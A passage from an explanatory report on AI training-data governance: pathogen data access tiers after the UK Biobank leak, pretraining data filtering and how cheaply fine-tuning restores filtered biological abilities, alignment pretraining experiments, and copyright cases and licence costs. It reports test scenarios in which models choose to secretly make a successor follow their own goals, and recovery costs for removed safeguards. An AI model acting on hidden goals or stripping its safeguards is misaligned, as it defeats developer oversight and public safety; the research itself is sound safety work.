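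UK Biobank has even less control over older copies. Until 2024 it let approved researchers download much of the data. About 1,500 institutions had permission to do so, and about 700 of them have failed to confirm that they deleted their copies. Even if each of 1,500 holders had only a 0.1% chance of leaking data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 78%. Researchers repeatedly uploaded data by accident when sharing their code on GitHub, and UK Biobank issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. One exposed dataset contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

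After the April leak, UK Biobank banned the institutions involved and shut the platform to everyone. It plans to have people check outputs until the automated system is ready, and it will admit only institutions that have deleted old data as required. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) concludes that vetting institutions and researchers isn't enough. The borrowed accounts support this, because the people who took the data weren't the ones who had passed the vetting.

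A leak of BDL-4 data could be worse. UK Biobank had removed names and addresses from the files, and it knows of no participant who was re-identified without their cooperation. Pathogen data has no equivalent protection, because the measurements themselves are the hazard. But far fewer people would need BDL-4 data. More than 22,000 researchers have used UK Biobank's data, so checking every output by hand would be a huge job. A dataset with a few dozen users would be much easier to supervise.

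### What restrictions cost researchers

The closure of UK Biobank's platform interrupted work around the world. UK Biobank notified 28,582 researchers in April, and some complained of missed thesis deadlines and threats to funded projects. In *UKB-RAP*, the chief executive's message to researchers, Collins (2026) announced that the platform would reopen gradually from September, at first without letting users download results. Users were still asking for access in mid-September. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months, but it doesn't expect to release new data until the first half of 2027.

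Reviewing access requests can be slow even when nothing goes wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions with little chance to appeal. The BDL proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and appeals to address these problems, but they would help only if the committees had enough staff and expertise to meet the deadlines.

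Scientists also have career reasons to publish openly. Universities have begun to reward researchers for releasing code and model weights, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* warns that promotion committees are unlikely to give restricted releases the same credit. Running a service for approved users also costs more than posting a file.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the restrictions would affect only a narrow part of biology, and that common standards could improve the quality of the data approved researchers receive. The scheme might also make it safer to publish biology models. If outsiders can't get the functional data needed to give a model a dangerous ability, its developer has less reason to keep the weights private. Like the rest of the proposal, this benefit depends on the assumption that models can't get the ability from open data.

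Outbreaks pose the most difficult trade-off, because delays can lead to deaths. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) compares this exemption with events in early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus attached to human cells, work that might fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to recognize a significant outbreak while its scale was still unclear.

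An exemption that took effect automatically, for instance when health authorities confirmed spread between people in several countries, would avoid waiting for a panel. But it could release a lot of data about outbreaks that soon fade. Any exemption is also permanent in practice, because a government can restore the rules when an outbreak ends but can't retrieve the copies, which would contain data on a virus recently confirmed to spread among people. Letting many scientists use a secure environment in an emergency would reduce this problem, provided they could get access within days.

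### Official policy in 2026

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on hazardous biological data after a 2025 conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA. No government appears to have adopted the BDLs or similar tiers for pathogen data since then. Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

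Official action has centered on data about people. After the UK Biobank leak, the British minister Ian Murray (2026) told Parliament in *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data* that he had asked the charity to pause access until it could technically prevent such downloads. UK Biobank's report says the health department would soon publish guidelines for secure data environments, which the platform would have to meet.

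In the United States, NIH's draft policy, open for comment until March 2026, would require controlled access for genomes, health records and several other kinds of human data from research it supports. Repositories would have to verify users' identities and review each request in advance, not just register users. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) objected to sorting data into rigid types and warned that prescriptive security standards would burden poorer institutions. A BDL scheme would probably face the same objections.

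NIH's draft policy doesn't apply to research that involves only non-human data, and it would remove non-human genomes from NIH's existing genomic data policy. If adopted unchanged, the draft would require a laboratory to protect a volunteer's genome but not to restrict access to a table of mutations that help a virus evade antibodies.

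## Choosing what a model is trained on

A developer can filter a table of viral mutations out of a model's training data even when the table is already public. Data filtering doesn't depend on secrecy, so it can work on material that every competitor already has. Publication may even make filtering easier, because a document is easier to recognize when people outside one laboratory have seen others like it.

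### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed public tests of filtering. The researchers tried to keep a language model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. To avoid handling truly dangerous material, they used 24,453 scientific documents on related subjects as a stand-in, along with a set of test questions called WMDP-Bio.

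Their filter had two stages. A language model extracted characteristic terms, such as "pathogen," from the 24,453 documents, and a program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. Matching words takes little compute, and about 92% of the documents passed without further checks. Harmless documents, such as a hospital's advice on washing hands, may also contain these terms, so the second stage examined the flagged documents more closely. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labeled examples, estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted material. The filter dropped documents that scored above a set threshold.

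A developer that would rather lose good documents than miss bad ones can skip the second stage and drop everything the word search flags. O'Brien and colleagues did this for most of their training data, removing 8.4% of the documents. They tried both versions on the last 50 billion tokens, where the word search alone removed 9.4% of the documents and the two stages together removed 5.0%.

The second stage used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. How much it uses depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the share would be less than 0.1% for a model ten times as large trained on the same text.

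O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Testing what the models didn't know was hard, because multiple-choice questions can often be answered without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

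### Whether the ignorance lasts

Developers usually make a model safer after pretraining, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update to the weights) are usually enough to bring it out again. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them.

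O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Both did about equally well on ordinary tests, but circuit breaking soon failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models gained no harmful knowledge from the same text, and they resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens from the biology documents themselves.

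However, 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of what the models had already trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run that size costs about $50 and that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the safeguard for less than $100. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that better-tuned attacks can greatly reduce the durability that researchers report. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps can probably manage several thousand more, but they expect the data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly hazardous collection might take much rarer expertise.

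The filter failed when the missing facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, because they could still read. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its developer had filtered out, as long as it was still on the web. The user could run the same search, so the model might not add much, though it could help a user who wouldn't understand the results. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, which is a reason to combine it with filtering. But no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

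A company that keeps its weights private can make use of this weakness. It could offer the filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of the removed material only for trusted users.

### Removing words instead of documents

Some documents mix harmless and unwanted material. An article on growing vegetables in water might mention outbreaks of E. coli and salmonella. A developer who wants a model that knows no medicine has to either drop the article and lose its gardening information or keep it and teach the model a little about disease.

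Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the unwanted tokens. A program labeled each token as medical or not, and in the strictest version they replaced the medical ones with a blank marker. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any.

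To measure the effect, the researchers estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text only as well as the filtered one did. For the largest models, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing used on the filtered model when they had removed tokens, and about 1/30 when they had dropped whole documents. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria." With tokens removed, the largest models did slightly worse in biology but no worse in unrelated subjects.

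Removing tokens also made it easier to teach a model when to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

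When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some of its other knowledge. They also warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. In that case, filtering, which now works better on larger models, would start to work worse as models grow.

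### Filters on biology models

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering training data as the usual safeguard for models of genes and proteins. The best-known case is Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out sequences unique to viruses and those on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Maiwald and colleagues report that this filtering made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins,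 with little loss on other proteins.

Black and colleagues have since restored a little of Evo 2's missing ability by fine-tuning it on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. They tested whether it could recognize mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, though it had never been trained on that virus. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, so their result may understate what fine-tuning can do.

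*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing such a recovery takes. After 0.72 hours of training on close relatives of a virus, using one Nvidia H100 chip, the model predicted that virus's sequences as well as it predicted harmless DNA. At $4 an hour, that is about $3. With more distant relatives, much longer training brought little or no improvement. Restoring some ability to predict the effects of mutations took 28.9 hours, or about $116. The correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without a filter. Wei and colleagues stress that the correlation is still modest and that nobody could readily exploit the model to cause harm.

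They also found that the filter had left some information in place. Without retraining Evo 2, they could predict the effects of mutations about as well from its internal representations by fitting a simple formula to several thousand laboratory measurements. Those measurements are the kind of functional data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict at the higher Biosecurity Data Levels.

### What recovery costs

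Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without its filter, so these experiments can't show how much of the loss fine-tuning recovers. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own protein models in matched pairs, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They then measured the correlation between the models' predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both sets of models. The filter therefore blocked most of the benefit of scale for viral proteins and almost none of it for other proteins. However, the filter mostly harmed predictions about retroviruses, and the evidence for other viral families was much weaker.

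The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. Recovery in the table below means that a filtered model guessed hidden parts of viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, and each model trained on 315 billion tokens. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, therefore needed 6 × 3 billion × 315 billion operations, or about 5,700 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations).

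| Parameters | Pretraining, in exaFLOPs | Recovery, in exaFLOPs | Recovery as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | About 280 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | About 1,230 | 4.1–4.6 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | About 5,700 | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that recovery costs $47 to $79 for the largest model, while pretraining would cost about $19,000 at the same prices. The range is wide because the researchers tested the models only at intervals, and it applies to the viral proteins that took longest to recover. At 650 million parameters, proteins from pathogens on government control lists took less than half as much computing.

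It's unclear whether recovery would take so little computing for very large models. In these experiments, recovery took a larger share of pretraining for the two larger models than for the smallest one in the table, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it took a smaller share for larger language models. If the share stayed at 0.3%, restoring a filtered subject to a model that took 10^25 operations to train would cost about $100,000, which would deter many individuals but few companies or governments. This estimate is rough because training such a model would take well over a thousand times as much computing as training the largest one that Maiwald and colleagues tested.

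### Why the results differ

Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine a model learns when its developer never gives it the medical text. The $79 that Maiwald and colleagues reported is the cost of recovery for someone who has the missing data. Filtering looked much weaker when Rathi and Radford gave the medical text back to their own models. A model trained without medical tokens needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning as one that had gone through unlearning, a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the model needed only 1.5 times as much.

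O'Brien and colleagues' results are also closer to Maiwald and colleagues' than they first appear. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on text amounting to about 0.055% of the pretraining data, and may have stopped too early to see a full recovery. Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model didn't recover until it had received between four and eight times that share.

The effect of leaving data out may also depend on the subject. Related proteins share many patterns, so a model can learn something about one from another. But answering a question about a particular laboratory finding may require a fact that appears in only a few papers, and a model that wasn't trained on them has little basis for an answer.

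### When the removed data is public

Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding the filtered-out data out of their estimate because most viral sequences are free to download. Someone who wants to undo such a filter therefore needs little more than a modest computing budget and some skill. If only three laboratories had the data, that person might be unable to get it, even with enough money for the computing.

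Restricting access isn't enough either, if one of those laboratories trains a model on the data and publishes the weights. What happens when a developer publishes a model depends on both controls:

| | The developer trains on the data | The developer filters it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can download the data** | The model comes with the ability | Others can restore the ability cheaply |
| **Few people hold the data** | The weights spread what the model learned | Others need data they can't easily get |

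Only the combination in the last cell seriously hinders an outsider, and it still has gaps. For instance, a developer might regain the ability by training on another model's answers.

Maiwald and colleagues found some support for narrow restrictions. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models did worse on those families but mostly as well as before on the rest. Evidently, data from more distant viruses couldn't fill the gap. But Wei and colleagues showed that close relatives can make up for a missing species, so a rule that restricted one notorious virus and left its relatives public would achieve little. Both experiments concern sequence data, and the results may differ for functional data.

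Filtering can also make a model less useful to legitimate users. Black and colleagues point out that a model with little knowledge of viruses may help less with vaccine design. In computer security, the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities like these.

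A company that keeps its weights private can reduce these drawbacks by offering two models. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for approved users. The company could make the fully capable version by training the filtered model on the missing subject, which would be far cheaper than building a second model from scratch.

### Filters that every developer can copy

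Nonrivalry makes secrecy harder but helps filtering spread, because a word list or a trained classifier can be copied as easily as a hazardous dataset. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models. Maiwald and colleagues defined one of their sets of dangerous viruses partly from public control lists, including the US government's and one that the Australia Group, an association of governments, maintains for export controls. Any developer can use these lists, which already exist for other purposes.

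Each developer that adopts a filter produces one more model without the ability. The cost of labeling can also fall, because one organization could label a shared web archive once and let other developers use the labels.

Developers can't safely share everything that filtering produces, though. The documents that a good filter removes form a large collection of hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private even though it covered only a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Someone looking for dangerous documents could also use the filter's classifier to find them.

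Companies that share a filter will also miss the same documents. A filter built mainly on English text may miss material in Arabic or in a diagram that it would catch in English, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats filtering other languages and media as an unsolved problem.

### Adding text to change how a model behaves

A developer can choose what to add to the training data as well as what to leave out. Language models train on a lot of writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research on models that deceive their developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such writing affects what a model does when told it is an AI assistant.

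They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One had trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most of the discussion of AI removed. The other two had trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these two saw documents describing AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other saw documents describing AI systems behaving badly.

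The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

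| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test, because a model can't do well on it just by repeating the added documents. The good examples still had a large effect on that test, while the bad ones had none. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples show an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen hardly any examples of AI systems facing such a choice.

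The difference persisted after later training. All four models went through the same fine-tuning and were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with the good examples picked the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

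Oddly, after fine-tuning, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to correct later. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why filtering out toxic text sometimes makes models easier to provoke. They suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in few documents, but it may work less well for general tendencies, because a model may need to have seen bad behavior to avoid it.

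Researchers also disagree about when to add such text. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of training, before fine-tuning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents and got better results when it did so from the beginning. Models that saw the reflections only late in training did no better on moral dilemmas about AI. The two studies used different texts and tests, so it's hard to say which result applies more widely.

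None of this shows that a powerful AI agent would behave well. The models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than acting safely over a long task. But other developers can try the method cheaply because Tice and colleagues published their synthetic documents, about 11 billion tokens in all. Tice and colleagues had also benefited from sharing, since their ordinary model started from one that O'Brien and colleagues had published. This spared them most of a training run of about 20,000 H100-hours, which would cost $80,000 at $4 an hour. The published documents include the bad examples, but Tice and colleagues consider the danger of releasing them small because someone who wants a badly behaved model has simpler ways to make one.

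### Developers that filter and developers that don't

Most leading AI companies do some filtering of training data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But O'Brien and colleagues found that companies that mention filtering harmful content don't say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result.

"Filtering" can also mean very different things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, but defers filters for specific kinds of harm until future models. A developer could accurately say that it filters for safety and still train on every virology paper it can find. The developer would also have difficulty proving to outsiders that it had used a filter.

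Companies have some reasons to filter less. Properly testing a filter means pretraining a model on the filtered data, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Text is also becoming scarcer relative to computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, a language model can do best with no quality filter at all. That finding concerns badly written or uninformative text, not hazardous text, but it suggests that a company with many chips may be reluctant to discard any data. A narrow filter removes much less. The narrowest one that Maiwald and colleagues tested removed 0.11% of the protein sequences. For a model with 650 million parameters, a filter that removed 42 times as many sequences had only about 1.6 times the effect.

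A developer that refuses to filter its training data can undermine those that do, especially if it publishes its weights. Wei and colleagues compared Evo 2 with ESM-2, an older open-weight protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. ESM-2 predicted the effects of viral mutations better than Evo 2 did before fine-tuning, so anyone who wanted such predictions could download ESM-2 despite the filtering of Evo 2's data.

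In biology, there are many developers to persuade. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The survey assessed 57 leading tools in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, and riskier tools were no less accessible than the others.

Filtering can still delay access to an ability if the ability appears only in models as large as the most capable ones and the developers of those models filter their data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Until an unfiltered open-weight model catches up, people who want the ability would need both the missing data and the weights of a capable model to restore it themselves.

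## Copyright, licences and blocked web crawlers

Copyright can force developers to leave out training text they would rather keep. It gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, and a developer has to copy a text before training a model on it. In Romer's terms, the law makes a nonrival good partly excludable. Books and articles remain available to read, but copyright owners can sue developers who copy them without permission.

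A copyright owner who wins a lawsuit usually gets money. A developer that can afford to pay can still train the model, so copyright makes AI more expensive without changing what it can do. Copyright has more effect when an owner refuses to license the work or charges more than some developers can afford. A court could also order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission used that remedy in a 2021 case that wasn't about copyright, when it made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures.

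### Training and piracy in the US courts

US law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be judged fair.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over how Anthropic had built a library of books. It had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Later it bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, because the model learned from them to write something different and the authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent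 library was not, even if Anthropic never trained on them.

Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. *Training on Trial* (2026) calls this one of the largest settlements in the history of US copyright litigation. The deal covered only books whose owners had registered them in time, so nobody was paid for most of the seven million copies, many of which were duplicates. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but didn't have to destroy or retrain any model. In the same month it announced that it had raised $13 billion, nearly nine times the settlement. Other developers now have a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them, but little reason to train on fewer books.

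Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but for different reasons. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but *Training on Trial* notes that this didn't decide the case for Chhabria. Chhabria was more concerned about market dilution, in which generated books flood the market and compete with human ones without copying any of them. But the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of it. According to *Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case*, they argued instead that Meta's Llama models could reproduce passages from their books and that Meta had damaged the market for training licenses. Chhabria considered the licensing argument circular, because an owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use. Chhabria wrote that the ruling showed only that these authors had "made the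 wrong arguments."

Authors with better evidence of dilution might therefore win, and developers might then need licences to train on novels. But the test concerns book sales, so a model that helps someone design a pathogen could pass if it has no effect on those sales.

In a June policy paper quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026), Google argues that governments should regulate "outputs, not inputs," and that copyright disputes should depend on whether a particular text or image copies an existing one, rather than on training. This is at least workable for copyright, since a court can compare two texts and award damages afterward. It suits dangerous abilities less well, because the harm may come before anyone has examined the output, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published.

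### The first appeal

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It competed with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters.

Court opinions are free for anyone to use, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Ross hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each posed a legal question and listed four to six passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers based many questions on headnotes, and the passages they graded "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

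Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to become a direct competitor. Ross objected that its customers never saw a headnote. The court answered that training was an intermediate step towards a rival research service and "minimally transformative at best," as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

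On the other factors, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the headnotes were largely factual, which slightly favored Ross. Ross had taken only a tiny part of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each one as a complete work. The court also noted that Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free opinions, but used the headnotes because that was easier. A competitor could presumably build the same search engine lawfully by paying lawyers to write questions from the opinions. The ruling makes such a system more expensive to build but doesn't prevent it.

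The court's statement of its holding rests on Ross's similar purpose and direct competition with Westlaw. By Brinsa's account, Thomson Reuters won on market harm because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports a much broader rule that the court's statement doesn't contain, under which training isn't fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging.

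The broader idea comes from the 2025 ruling that Ross appealed, in which the trial judge wrote that the effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough." Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quotes this line and criticizes the judge for treating market harm as more important than the other factors, but says the finding of harm might be reasonable because Ross set out to compete. Thomson Reuters made the licensing argument again at the appeal hearing, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross answered that no such market existed because nobody else had used headnotes for AI. If a court adopted the broader rule, every new license deal would make unlicensed training harder to defend, so the large companies that can afford such deals would make it harder for everyone else to train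 on data for free.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, expects the decision to influence generative AI cases (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). The passage on intermediate steps is probably the most useful to copyright owners, because companies that train chatbots also say that users never see the books used in training. However, a search engine built to replace Westlaw has a much narrower purpose than a chatbot that writes code and answers questions about cooking. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately.

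Ross never benefited from the years of argument because it closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Thomson Reuters had also refused it a license. So copyright denied data to one actor quite effectively, but the owner chose the target and picked a competitor. A government that wanted to keep data from a hostile laboratory couldn't count on owners to target that laboratory.

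### Facts that nobody owns

Critics of the Ross decision think it protects too much. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contends that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which an author can't own the wording of a fact if there are only a few ways to put it. Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) made the same complaint about the earlier ruling and argued that headnotes repeating or lightly paraphrasing a judge's words showed hardly any creativity.

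All sides agree that copyright does not cover facts, so it is a poor tool for controlling hazardous data. A table showing how each mutation affects a virus consists of measurements. Copyright may protect the article around the table, but in the United States anyone can copy the numbers into a new file. The European Union gives database makers a separate right against large-scale extraction, which may offer somewhat more protection.

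Many scientists also want others to reuse their work. They often publish under open licences such as Creative Commons Attribution, which allows any use as long as the user credits the author, and they can't revoke that permission for people who already have a copy. A virology paper may therefore be among the legally safest texts to train on, while training on a cookbook could lead to a lawsuit. A developer that followed copyright law might produce a model that knows less about recent novels without reducing what it knows about pathogens.

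### Opting out in Europe, and not in Singapore

A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. Reservations for online material must be machine-readable. Research organizations may mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner has opted out. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations. According to its preamble, this applies wherever they trained the model.

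The research exception can weaken an opt-out because data is easy to pass on. LAION, a German nonprofit, built a public list of billions of captioned images that companies also used. A photographer sued it for copying a picture from a site whose terms prohibited automated downloads. A Hamburg court ruled in LAION's favor in 2024 under the research exception, and an appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. A company that downloads the same pictures still needs its own legal basis, but LAION's list spares it much of the work of finding them.

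The directive also allows miners to keep lawfully made copies for as long as they need them for mining, so an owner who opts out today may have little control over a copy made last year. Owners may have more control over text that a model memorizes. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, and that the mining exception didn't cover them.

Singapore gives owners much less say. Its Copyright Act of 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, including by companies, and voids contract terms that forbid it. The user must have lawful access, though, which someone who gets around a paywall doesn't have. A Singaporean publisher therefore can't opt articles on an open page out of AI training, but it can still restrict access by charging for entry. Owners there rely mostly on technical barriers, whereas in Europe a line of code stating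 the owner's wishes has legal force.

A developer could respond by training where the law is most permissive. The AI Act is meant to prevent this by applying its copyright duty to models that companies offer in Europe, but this works only on developers that want European customers.

### What a license costs

News Corp's deal with OpenAI comes to about $50 million a year. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. HarperCollins offered authors a deal that year in which an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year license, with half going to the author.

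That split is unusually generous, since Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most documented deals pay nothing to the people who created the material. Reddit, for instance, gets the money for posts its users wrote. A publisher may have no duty to share licensing income with its writers, depending on their contracts.

Prices like these soon add up:

| | Books | Price per book | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
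| The Anthropic settlement | About 500,000 | $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| A large library at the HarperCollins price | 10 million | $5,000 | $50 billion |

The $3,000 compensated owners for past piracy and gave Anthropic no right to use the books in future, while the $5,000 HarperCollins price buys three years of use, after which the publisher can ask for more. A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so the HarperCollins price is nearly four cents per token. Ten trillion tokens at that price would cost about $375 billion.

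No developer is likely to pay that much, partly because *Bartz* allows a cheaper route. If a company may buy a printed book, scan it and train on it, it doesn't need a licence. Suppose buying and scanning a used copy costs $20. Ten million books would then cost $200 million, 1/250 of the licence fees. A higher court could still disagree with Alsup, and some developers will pay for clean digital files and legal certainty. But the cheaper route limits what most publishers can charge for books that are already in print.

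Very few organizations could pay $50 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could in principle, since its capital spending in 2025 was about $90 billion. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3, has far less. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models over five years, enough to license about 30,000 books. Licensing prices this high and the cost of negotiating with thousands of publishers would both favor the largest firms.

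High licensing fees might help safety by reducing the number of developers, since five are easier to regulate than five hundred. But the companies that could afford the fees are mostly the ones building the most capable models. The fees would do little to slow these companies, and would hold back universities and small firms, including some that study how to make models safer.

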